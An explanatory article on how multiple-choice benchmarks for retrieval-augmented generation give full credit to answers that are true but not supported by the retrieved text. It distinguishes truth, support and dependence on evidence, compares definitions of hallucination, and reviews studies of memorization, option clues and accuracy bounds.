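# Why multiple-choice tests miss right but unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented generation

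## How retrieval-augmented systems answer questions and how they are scored

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by combining a search engine with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write more text. The system first searches a collection of documents, such as legal texts, patient records, company manuals or government health guidance, for a few passages that seem relevant to the question. It then adds these passages to the prompt, which is the text the model works from, and the model writes its answer.

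Much of the interest in RAG comes from two weaknesses of language models used without retrieval. They produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, and they lack information that was not in their training data. With RAG, an operator can replace an outdated document without retraining the model, and a reader can in principle check an answer against the retrieved passages. But a RAG system can also give a correct answer that those passages do not support, and a common scoring method gives that answer full credit.

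### From documents to an answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the work of a retrieval-augmented system into two phases. In the first, before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that lie close together. The software stores the vectors in a database.

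The second phase begins when a question arrives. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the database returns the *k* chunks whose vectors are nearest to it. Nearness is often measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. These chunks are the retrieved text, which many papers call the context. The system combines them with the question in a prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

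These systems search collections of very different sizes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, split 687 UK government documents on public health into 5,358 chunks. They also combined the vector search with an older keyword search, which ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, and the combination beat either method alone. Each of their test questions came from one known chunk. Their best set-up ranked that chunk first for 80% of the questions and in the first ten for 99%. So even a good search step that returns only one chunk will fairly often miss the one the question was written for.

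Many prompts also include an instruction, such as "Answer using only the context," which ends the template that Kim and colleagues use as an illustration. Nothing in the pipeline enforces this instruction, so the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

### Two sources for any statement

What a model learned in training and can state without any document is its model memory; papers call it parametric knowledge, because it sits in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Any statement in a RAG answer can therefore come from the retrieved text, from model memory, or from some mixture of the two. The formula for one version of the original system makes this visible:

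$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *z* one retrieved passage. The first factor is the weight that the search step gives to the passage. The second is the probability that the model, with parameters *θ*, writes *y* after reading the question and the passage. The model's memory is stored in *θ*, which appears in every term of the sum. An answer can therefore get a high probability because *z* states it or because *θ* already encodes it, and the wording may be the same either way. Most later systems skip the sum and paste all the passages into one prompt, but their answers can still come from either the passages or the model's memory.

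Lewis and colleagues observed their own system using model memory. They had it write quiz clues, including one about Ernest Hemingway, and tracked which retrieved document carried the most weight at each word. A document mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* dominated as the title began, but after the first word or so its weight no longer stood out from the others, suggesting that the model could finish the title without it. To test this, they gave "The Sun" to a model with no search step, and it completed the title.

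They also counted the cases in which no retrieved document contained the right answer. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, their system still answered 11.8% of these cases correctly. They listed this as an advantage of the design, since a system that can only copy answers from passages would score zero on them. That was reasonable in 2020, when the aim was to get more answers right. Some of the system's correct answers in these cases may have drawn on clues in the documents. The others are early examples of right but unsupported answers, which are true answers that the retrieved text neither states nor implies.

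How often a model can answer correctly without support from the retrieved documents depends on the subject. Kim and colleagues write that a model cannot make up for information the search step failed to find. This is convincing for facts that no training data contained, such as a patient's blood pressure last Tuesday, but much less so for facts that thousands of web pages repeat. They acknowledge that a model can often answer general-knowledge questions correctly without the documents. Legal deadlines, drug doses and tax thresholds are mostly public facts of this second kind.

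### Question formats and why multiple choice became usual

A closed-ended question, such as multiple choice or yes/no, has a fixed list of answers, while an open-ended question lets the model answer in its own words. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines the usual multiple-choice question as having one correct option and distractors, which are wrong answers that sound plausible. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%.

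Multiple choice is attractive because it is easy to grade. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading an open-ended question as deciding whether the model's response belongs to the set of correct answers. Usually nobody can write out the whole set, because one fact can be phrased in so many ways. Experts can judge responses one at a time, but this is slow and expensive. Multiple choice reduces the set to a single option, so a few lines of code can grade ten thousand responses with no room for dispute over the marks. The scores of two systems that took the same test are also directly comparable.

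Frederick J. Kelly introduced the multiple-choice format in the 1910s, in a reading test for Kansas pupils, as a quick and objective replacement for graded essays. The US Army began using it to test recruits in 1917, and scoring machines later made it cheap enough for mass use. Kelly came to regret part of this and warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts. The format became standard for testing language models once researchers found that they could put a question and all its options into a prompt. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on a popular public leaderboard. But they estimate that at most 7.2% of users' requests in a log of shared ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare given answers, and nearly all the rest asked for free text.

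Grading free-text answers has only recently become cheap. Chandak and colleagues gave a second language model the correct answer and asked it only whether a response matched. On mathematics problems, a small grader agreed with a strict rule-based check at 0.97, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because it passed models that could not produce the answer without the options. Older models matched answers poorly, which helps explain the long reliance on multiple choice. Matching removes the list of options, but it still compares the response only with a reference answer and does not check it against the retrieved text.

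### From MIRAGE to the mixed benchmarks of 2026

The medical benchmark MIRAGE is an example of how multiple-choice questions came to be used to test RAG. Xiong, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), taking 7,663 questions from five existing sets, all closed-ended. They chose multiple choice because it is practical on a large scale and earlier studies had used it. They also tried to make the test realistic. They removed the supporting documents that came with some of the questions, so that a system had to find its own, and they hid the options from the search step because a doctor with a question has no options to type in. The model did see the options when it answered.

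| Question set | Questions | Options | GPT-4 without documents | GPT-4 with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 1,089 | 4 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA-US (exams) | 1,273 | 4 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 4,183 | 4 | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA* (research literature) | 500 | 3 | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ-Y/N (research literature) | 618 | 2 | 84.3% | 92.6% |
| Average of the five | | | 73.4% | 80.0% |

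With retrieved documents, GPT-4's average score rose from 73.4% to 80.0%. The whole rise comes from the two literature sets, which are small but count as much in the average as the large ones. On the three examination sets, GPT-4 did slightly worse with documents than without. It could evidently answer many examination questions without them, so a correct letter chosen with documents in the prompt did not show where the answer came from. Checking would be difficult because the examination sets, which contain about 85% of the questions, have no labels for the documents that support the correct answers. The models also wrote out their reasoning before choosing, but Xiong and colleagues leave the evaluation of that reasoning to future work.

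These question sets are still heavily used. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) reports results on all five. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses four of them and scores each response by extracting the option letter with a script. Its average score rose from 72.8% without retrieval to 78.6% with it. *HYPER* (2026) argues that medical multiple choice is a clean setting for studying retrieval, but acknowledges that models can answer many of the questions from memory.

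Newer medical benchmarks mix question formats. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) contains 14,816 items from 13 datasets in English and Chinese. Roughly 62% are multiple choice, including questions about links between drugs, genes and diseases that Li and Zhu converted to that format. Other items ask a model to extract facts from a text, such as which drugs interact, and 2,319 (about 16%) require long free-text answers. For the long answers, Li and Zhu used a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, to compare responses in pairs for usefulness, readability, knowledge and reasoning, but not for whether the retrieved text supported them. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) also combines extraction, short answers and multiple choice, but it does check whether the retrieved passages contained the answer.

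A system's score can depend heavily on the question format. Feldman and colleagues tested the same eleven models on official health guidance, using both multiple-choice and free-text questions. On multiple choice, ten of the models scored between 95.6% and 99.5%. In free text, even the best model kept within the guidance in only 64% of its answers, according to a model judge, and added some claim or piece of advice in the rest. The 64% probably understates how many answers were supported, because the judge was given only the chunk that each question came from. An addition counted against the model even if it came from another retrieved chunk.

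### An invented example: the tenant's deposit

In an invented example, a tenant asks a tenants' advice service's RAG assistant how soon a landlord must return a deposit. A multiple-choice version of the question offers 14, 21, 30 and 60 days as answers. The right answer in the tenant's jurisdiction is 30 days.

The search step returns a passage about deposit disputes. A tenant can learn from it where to complain, which form to use and that complaining is free. The passage contains no deadline, but the assistant picks 30.

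Without the multiple-choice options, the assistant answers the same question in a short paragraph that makes five claims. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own.

| Claim in the free-text answer | True? | In the retrieved passage? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days | Yes | No |
| Where the tenant can complain | Yes | Yes |
| Which form the tenant must use | Yes | Yes |
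| Complaining is free | Yes | Yes |
| A landlord who returns the deposit late owes double | No | No |

The 30-day deadline cannot have come from the passage. The assistant may have learned the rule in training, or it may have picked up a figure that is common elsewhere and happens to be correct here. On the multiple-choice test, it could also have guessed, with a one-in-four chance of being right. The passage doesn't support the double penalty either, yet a tenant would read both claims, stated with equal confidence, alongside three facts that it does support.

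The multiple-choice test records only whether the assistant's choice matches the answer key. The key has 30 and the assistant picked 30, so it gets full marks, the same as an assistant that found the deadline in the housing code.

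## Right, supported and dependent on the evidence: three properties of an answer

The tenant's assistant gave the right deadline, 30 days, although the passage in its prompt contained no deadline. Explaining what is wrong with that answer requires distinguishing three properties. An answer is right if it is true, supported if the retrieved text states or implies it, and dependent on the evidence if different retrieved text would have changed it. An answer can have any one of these properties without the other two, and an answer key checks only whether it is right.

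### Truth and support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test of support. A statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it once "According to this passage" is put in front. For the passage about deposit disputes, a reader would agree with "According to this passage, complaining is free" but not with "According to this passage, the landlord must return the deposit within 30 days."

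Rashkin and colleagues gave human raters some rules for applying the test. Answers are often fragments, so raters first work out what "30 days" means from the question, with the source hidden so that it can't influence their reading. They then check every piece of information, and one unsupported detail fails the whole answer. They must also ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. That last rule may look odd, but it keeps support apart from truth, and the two can come apart in both directions:

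| | The retrieved text supports the answer | The retrieved text does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | The search step returns the section of the housing code with the 30-day limit. The assistant answers "30 days". | The search step returns only the passage about disputes. The assistant answers "30 days". |
| The answer is false | The search step returns a leaflet from before the law changed, when the limit was 21 days. The assistant answers "21 days". | The search step returns only the passage about disputes. The assistant answers that a late landlord owes double. |

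The assistant that answers "21 days" has followed its instructions and copied its source accurately. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a wrong answer can carry a correct citation. A support check would pass "21 days" and an answer key would fail it, while the results would be reversed for the unsupported "30 days". So neither check can replace the other, and a support check is not just a stricter accuracy score.

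An answer can be unsupported because the passage doesn't address it or because the passage contradicts it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of contradiction. If the passage states that water has a smell, the answer "water is odorless" is true but contradicts the passage.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into formulas, restated here as conditions for passing. An answer *a* consists of claims *c*, and *R* is the text that a grader compares them with. The sign ⊢ means "establishes", and ¬*c* is the denial of *c*:

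$$a \text{ passes on support} \iff R \vdash c \text{ for every } c \text{ in } a$$

$$a \text{ passes on truth} \iff R \nvdash \neg c \text{ for every } c \text{ in } a, \text{ and every specific } c \text{ is true}$$

An answer fails the first formula, which tests support, if *R* does not establish every claim in it. It fails the second, which tests truth, only if *R* contradicts a claim or if a specific claim, such as a date or a number, is untrue. The assistant's paragraph would fail on support and pass on truth if its false remark about double payment were removed, because the deadline it gives is correct but does not appear in the passage.

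Valjakka and colleagues wrote these formulas for quiz-style questions, where *R* is a set of reference answers that a grader can presume correct. To judge truth, a grader needs an *R* more reliable than the text the search step returned. If *R* were the retrieved text, an assistant that answered "30 days" with the old leaflet in its prompt would fail the truth test for contradicting the leaflet, even though the leaflet is wrong.

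### Which text has to support the answer

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the designers of every test of this kind must choose what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict, though they often leave these choices unstated. In a retrieval system, at least three sources could be the one that should support an answer: the retrieved text, the whole document collection, and the proper authority in the world, which for a deposit deadline is the law now in force.

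Suppose the housing code is in the advice service's collection but the search step misses it. The collection then supports the answer "30 days", but the retrieved text does not. The difference matters to the operator, who would need to improve the search step if it missed the document, or add the document if the collection lacked it. The tenant sees a passage with no deadline in either case, so "supported" on its own means supported by the retrieved text.

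The collection can also support an answer that the authority does not, as the old leaflet shows. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined both source quality and support for claims in the summaries that Google places above its search results. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% had no support in the cited pages. The quality of the sources was largely independent of how accurately the summaries reported them, so a citation to a good page gave little assurance that the page supported the claim, and an accurately reported claim could easily come from a poor page.

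Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, adds a fourth candidate, the model's training data. He compared each sentence of an answer with the retrieved paragraphs and with the most similar documents he could find in the training data. One model, asked when the Sagrada Família in Barcelona would be finished, answered 2026. The retrieved paragraph called the church unfinished and gave no date, but a training document mentioned 2026. Asked when the Brisbane Broncos, an Australian rugby league club, last won the premiership, the same model answered 2006. The retrieved paragraph supported this answer, but none of the training documents he found did. Both answers matched the answer key, so both count as correct in an accuracy score, although the retrieved text supports only the one about the Broncos.

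The Broncos answer also shows why a test of support needs a date. The club won again in 2025, so "2006" is now false, but the old paragraph still supports it.

### Hard cases

A strict reader could fail almost any answer for relying on common knowledge. Bao and colleagues treat the first name as a harmless addition when an answer refers to "Joe Biden" and the passage only to "President Biden". Their annotators also accepted a summary that called *Finding Dory* a film, though the passage did not. But they rejected a summary that described 77,984 confirmed cases in China and more than two dozen other countries in February 2020 as cases of a disease, because the passage never mentioned a disease. It is hard to see why they treated the two summaries differently. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to assume nothing beyond the text, noting that background knowledge varies from person to person.

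A workable compromise is to use common knowledge to identify who or what a passage is about, but never to supply the answer to the question. The tenant is asking because he or she doesn't know the 30-day rule, even though every housing lawyer in the city may know it.

A calculation is supported when the text contains all its inputs, and the support weakens as the reader has to add more. If a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the statement that he was 25 at the time. Rashkin and colleagues accept this, but they also describe a harder case, in which a text gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes and the answer gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The addition is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy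 and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. Rounding can also make support harder to judge. Bao and colleagues list "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes as a case on which reasonable people differ.

A paraphrase that drops a hedge is unsupported, even if it repeats nearly every word of the source. Bao and colleagues give the example of "The Earth was believed flat" turning into "The Earth was flat". Liu and colleagues also treat "X is likely true" and "X is true" as different claims. Stolfo's automatic checker missed this mistake when the model wrote that the Sagrada Família will be finished in 2026. The training document gave 2026 only as a goal, but the checker accepted it as support. In the tenant's case, a passage might read "landlords usually return deposits within 30 days", and the assistant might answer that they must. The answer is true because the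 law requires it, but the passage doesn't support it because it describes only what landlords usually do.

A model can also add a true detail from memory. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news story about a London mayoral election that did not mention the year. A model's summary correctly added "2016", and so did the human-written summary. Rashkin and colleagues would fail both, as they fail the answer that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" when the document gives only the year. A test that accepted the election year because it is true would also have to accept the deposit deadline, which is another correct detail from memory. Still, failing a news summary for adding the year seems harsh, because the year helps the reader and is easy to look up.

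### When the answer would have been the same anyway

Suppose now that the search step works and puts the section of the housing code in the prompt. The assistant answers "30 days" and cites that section. The answer is true and supported, but it may not depend on the passage. The model may have produced the figure from memory and then cited the passage because it agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and their experiment with one retrieval-oriented model suggests that it is common.

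Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference between an answer that the evidence supports and one that depends on it with a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that read the answer in the first document and a model that recalled it from training can both write "Berlin" and cite the first document. Readers can't tell from the answer which model used the document. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Many other papers use "faithful" to mean only that the document supports the statement, so readers need to check how each paper uses the word.

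To check for a causal effect, an evaluator could change the text, for example by replacing 30 with 45 in the housing code, and ask the question again. If the assistant now answers 45, its answer depends on the passage. If it still answers 30, the answer does not depend on the passage, but this does not quite prove that the model ignored the passage the first time. The model may have used the original passage, then answered from memory when the changed figure looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues allow for this possibility by expecting such a change to produce either a new statement or the old one reached in a different way.

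An answer can also depend on a passage that does not support it. The passage about disputes might name the tenant's state, which could lead the model to recall that state's 30-day rule instead of another state's. The answer would change without the passage, even though the passage doesn't give a deadline.

An answer can be true and well cited without depending on the retrieved text, but replacing a document updates only the answers that do depend on it. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that the deadline is 30 days, and the tenant opens the cited housing code and finds the same number. Dependence hardly matters to that tenant. But if the legislature later shortens the deadline to 21 days and the operator replaces the document, an assistant that relied on the code will change its answer, while one that relied on its training may keep telling tenants 30.

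### What "hallucination" means

Researchers disagree about whether a right but unsupported answer is a hallucination. In Liu and colleagues' history of the term, it came into use in machine translation for output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source did not support, true or false. As models began answering questions without any source, it came to mean false statements in general. Researchers still have not agreed on whether to tolerate true additions in a summary, a disagreement Maynez and colleagues noted in 2020.

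Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, take the strict view. They collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models in three retrieval-style tasks, and annotators marked every stretch of text that departed from the source. The annotators sorted these into four types:

- An evident conflict contradicts the source outright. The data on a restaurant show that it does not take reservations, and the response states that it does.
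- A subtle conflict shifts the meaning, as when a law against "disparaging" trademarks becomes one against "disqualified" trademarks.
- Evident baseless information is a plain addition. The data list takeout, and the response offers takeout and delivery.
- Subtle baseless information is a small inference, such as turning the onions in a recipe into cooked onions.

Baseless information was far more common than conflict, especially in question answering. Niu and colleagues count a baseless detail as a hallucination even when it may be true, such as the name of a local official whom the source does not name. They reason that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their training data go out of date, and that operators therefore usually instruct models not to add facts of their own. But they gave these details an extra label so that other researchers could count them differently.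 The label covers 1,928 of the 14,289 marked stretches of text (13.5%), and 846 of the 2,927 in question answering (about 29%). It means only that a detail may be true, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how much unsupported text is right.

Bao and colleagues also define hallucination as a departure from the source, but they sort cases by how a reader would take them. A benign hallucination is a clear addition that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports and that a reader would accept or even welcome. An unwanted one either contradicts the passage or adds something false that can't be inferred from it. Questionable cases are those people disagree about. There is a good case for a benign category in summarization. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the content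 models add to summaries is true and can give useful background.

Stolfo reserves the word "hallucination" for text that has no basis in either the retrieved documents or the training data. He wants to separate what a model made up from what it learned, even if what it learned may be false. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, defines a hallucination as an incorrect response, because incorrect responses are what ultimately matter to users. *HalluScore* (2026) also treats every hallucination as an error, but it counts an error as a hallucination only if the model has produced an unsupported fact.

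Applied to three of the assistant's possible answers, these definitions give different verdicts:

| Is it a hallucination? | "30 days", with no deadline in the passage | "21 days", copied from the old leaflet | "A late landlord owes double", with no such rule in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Yes, with a label for possible truth | No | Yes |
| Bao and colleagues | Yes, but benign if readers accept it | No | Yes, unwanted |
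| Stolfo | No, if the training data contain the rule | No | Yes, unless the training data contain the same mistake |
| Sardana | No | Yes | Yes |

The choice of definition also changes measured results. Bao and colleagues had ten models from 2024 summarize the same 66 passages, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about the summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth. When benign and questionable cases were included, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to a tie for seventh. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for truth, then had seven models judge the same answers. Most of the models agreed better with the people when asked about truth than when asked about support. Valjakka and colleagues note, however, that support is often the intended standard for retrieval systems.

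Sardana's definition is poorly suited to finding right but unsupported answers. If the labels follow truth alone, a detector that flags the assistant's "30 days" is marked as raising a false alarm. The benign category has a less obvious weakness, which is that readers can accept an addition as true only if they already know it is or can easily check. They often can with a president's first name, but seldom with a legal deadline or a drug dose, where people ask because they do not know. Niu and colleagues' strict rule suits these cases better, even though it also rules out some harmless additions.

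Calling an answer false, unsupported or independent of the evidence avoids most of the dispute over the word "hallucination". These are three different faults, and each has a different test. "Hallucination" is then useful only for reporting work that uses the term, in the sense defined there.

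## What a multiple-choice score leaves out

The tenant's assistant got full marks for an unsupported answer. This can happen on any multiple-choice test, because the score depends only on whether the system's choice matches the answer key. A system can choose the right option without using the retrieved text. The score therefore counts right answers that the text supports together with right answers that it doesn't, and nobody can work out from the total how many there were of each.

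### How a system can reach the right option

A model may choose the right option by finding the answer in the retrieved text, recalling it from training, working it out from the options, or guessing. Withholding the retrieved text shows how often a model can answer correctly without it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots that search the web 2,100 five-option questions about same-day BBC stories. They then turned search off for the questions from the US and Canada. The stories were too recent to be in the training data, and random guessing would score 20%, but the chatbots still chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time. With search they scored 89% to 97%.

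Blind guessing doesn't explain these scores. A model that knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, so a score of 57% means *k* is about 46%. Presumably the chatbots knew the background to many stories and could infer which option fitted. The pattern also appears outside news. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models keep about half of their multiple-choice accuracy on questions about videos without the video.

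*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with and without retrieved documents. How much the model could answer from memory varied widely, even among programming questions. On one set, it scored 88% without documents and 86% with a basic retrieval system. On another, about a single code repository, its score rose from 21% to 76%. A right answer is therefore decent evidence that the documents mattered in the repository set, but almost no evidence of that in the first set.

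A model may also remember the test itself. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of them. On average, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Questions that are easy to answer may also be easy to reconstruct, so memory of the test probably explains only a small part of the scores.

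### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer 100 four-option questions. A's search step returns text containing the answers to 80. A gets all 80 right and guesses the other 20. B's search step returns text containing the answers to only 40. B gets those right, recalls the answers to 40 more from training, and guesses the last 20. On average, one guess in four is right, so both systems score about 85%.

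| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the retrieved text | 80 | 40 |
| Right from memory | 0 | 40 |
| Right by guessing (expected) | 5 | 5 |
| **Expected score** | **85** | **85** |
| Right but unsupported | 5 | 45 |

Each score is 80 plus the number of correct guesses out of 20, so luck affects both in the same way, and repeating the test doesn't help tell A from B. The difference would show up only on questions that memory can't answer, such as those about rules newer than the training data. If the search steps worked as well as before, A's expected score would still be 85, while B's would be 55 (40 plus a quarter of 60).

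The example assumes that the retrieved text lacked the answers B gave from memory. If the text had contained them and B had not used it, those 40 answers would be supported by the text but would not depend on it. B would then have only 5 right but unsupported answers, and its score would still be 85.

### What accuracy can and cannot pin down

Accuracy becomes more informative when someone also measures how often the retrieved text contains the answer. Let *a* be the accuracy, *h* the share of questions whose retrieved text holds the answer, and *u* the share of all questions that get a right but unsupported answer. The right option has support exactly when the text holds the answer, so at most a share *h* of the questions can get an answer that is both right and supported. If *a* is larger than *h*, at least *a* − *h* must be right without support. On the other side, *u* can't exceed *a*,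 because all these answers are right, and it can't exceed 1 − *h*, because they all fall on questions whose text lacks the answer. Together these limits give:

$$\max(0,\; a-h) \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min(a,\; 1-h)$$

For A, with *a* = 0.85 and *h* = 0.80, the right but unsupported share lies between 5% and 20%. For B, with the same *a* but *h* = 0.40, it lies between 45% and 60%. The true share is at the bottom of the range for both systems because they answer correctly whenever the text holds the answer. The share for a system that misreads some passages would be higher in its range, since the system would need more unsupported right answers to reach the same accuracy.

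If *h* is unknown, an accuracy of 85% is compatible with any unsupported share from 0% to 85%. Once *h* is known, the gap between the two bounds on *u* is at most the error rate, 1 − *a*, so the maximum gap shrinks as accuracy rises. At 95% accuracy, knowing *h* narrows *u* to a range of at most five percentage points. Finding *h* requires checking the retrieved text for every question, as Sivakumar and colleagues do in *RAG-X*.

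An evaluator can also measure *u* directly by judging each answer twice, once for correctness and once for support. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) does this for 16,800 answers. A separate judge compared every claim with the retrieved evidence, without seeing the reference answer. Of all the answers, 42.0% were correct and supported, and 0.9% were correct but unsupported. So right but unsupported answers can be rare, probably because a model remembers little about a retailer's business data. The 42.9% accuracy alone would not have shown how few of the correct answers were unsupported.

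### Clues in the options

The answer options can themselves help a model find the right answer, though they are not part of the retrieved text. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question, it reached 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the older MMLU, which has four options and draws on exams for people, it reached 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and wrong options written this way seem to be easier to spot.

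This result shows that the options contain clues, but not that models rely on them. The small model was trained specifically for this task, and without that training it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model that also sees the question might not use such shortcuts. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) supports this caution. Letting models reason before answering raised their accuracy in 27 of 36 pairings of model and benchmark when they saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) likewise found that models had no consistent advantage on questions with shortcuts, and argues that success from the options alone overstates the problem.

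A more direct test is to give a model the same question with and without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models this way on 2,576 medical questions. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. A model judge graded the free-text answers, and an outside expert who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

Part of that fall occurs because some questions make no sense without their options, not because the options contain clues. One question in the set asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only about half of the questions in two popular benchmarks can stand alone. When questions can stand alone, the fall can be small. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026)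 restated 162 clinical cases as requests for a diagnosis. DeepSeek R1's score fell from 86.4% with options to 80.9% without, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.7% to 88.9%.

Liu, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of incomplete questions by starting with short factual questions that people had written without options. They then added five plausible wrong answers to each. If options helped only by allowing guesses, a model's new score could not exceed its old score plus a sixth of the questions it had missed. For example, a model that scored 40% in free text could reach at most 50%. The models consistently exceeded this limit, so the options helped them in some way other than allowing guesses.

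That extra help may often be recognition. A model may fail to produce a fact but still prefer it once it appears in a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that recognition also holds up better under pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller. Free-text answers lost about 21% of the accuracy they could lose, while multiple-choice answers lost about 5%. The gap remained when the wrong options closely resembled the right one. A tenant asking a question doesn't supply four options, so an assistant that can only recognize "30 days" among them is of little use.

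### No way to abstain, and no marks for reasons

The best answer to the tenant's question was that the passage gives no deadline. This was not one of the four options, so the assistant could not have chosen it even if it had detected that the deadline was missing. The scoring also favored guessing, since a random guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing.

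The score also doesn't measure the model's reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a model that rejects the wrong options through faulty reasoning, picks the right one and gets the mark. In ordinary multiple-choice tests, they found that the reasoning didn't match the chosen option in 18% of cases. When they replaced the right option with "none of the above", the rate rose to 50%. Sometimes the model correctly ruled out an option in its reasoning and then chose it.

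Calculation problems make the gap easier to see, because a grader can check whether the model can do the sum. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models that choose an option with models that compute the answer in code. The models that chose an option scored 12 to 27 points higher, even after a correction for guessing. Nineteen of the study's 67 problem templates had faulty answer keys. Removing those templates raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. Evidently, the models had often chosen the option in the key even when it was wrong.

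### A cancer benchmark with and without options

*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with and without retrieval. Its benchmark, MSIC-Bench, has 511 questions about cancers with microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that helps doctors choose a treatment. A basic tier of 250 questions covers clinical guidelines, and an advanced tier of 261 covers findings from research papers. Zhang and colleagues made the open-ended version by deleting the answer options, and two experts graded the responses.

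On the basic tier, without retrieval, Claude Opus 4 answered 93.6% of the questions correctly with answer options and 71.6% without them. Guessing explains some of this difference, since 108 of the 250 questions are true or false and random guesses would be right about half the time on those.

Retrieval helped in both formats when the documents suited the questions, but the benefit was much easier to see in free text. On the basic tier, the best multiple-choice score with retrieved guidelines was 97.2%, only 3.6 points above Claude's score without them (93.6%). On the open-ended advanced questions, Claude's score rose from 63.6% with a prompt that simulated a panel of experts to 89.3% with the matching research collection and 89.7% with both collections. A developer who looked only at the basic multiple-choice results might conclude that retrieval was barely worth adding.

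Zhang and colleagues also had Claude answer the advanced multiple-choice questions with passages from the guidelines, which were not the source of those questions. The prompt told it to use both the passages and its internal knowledge. It got 190 of 261 questions right, or 72.8%. Even if the passages held the answers to half of the questions, which is a generous assumption, at least 22.8% of its answers, or about 60, would be right but unsupported.

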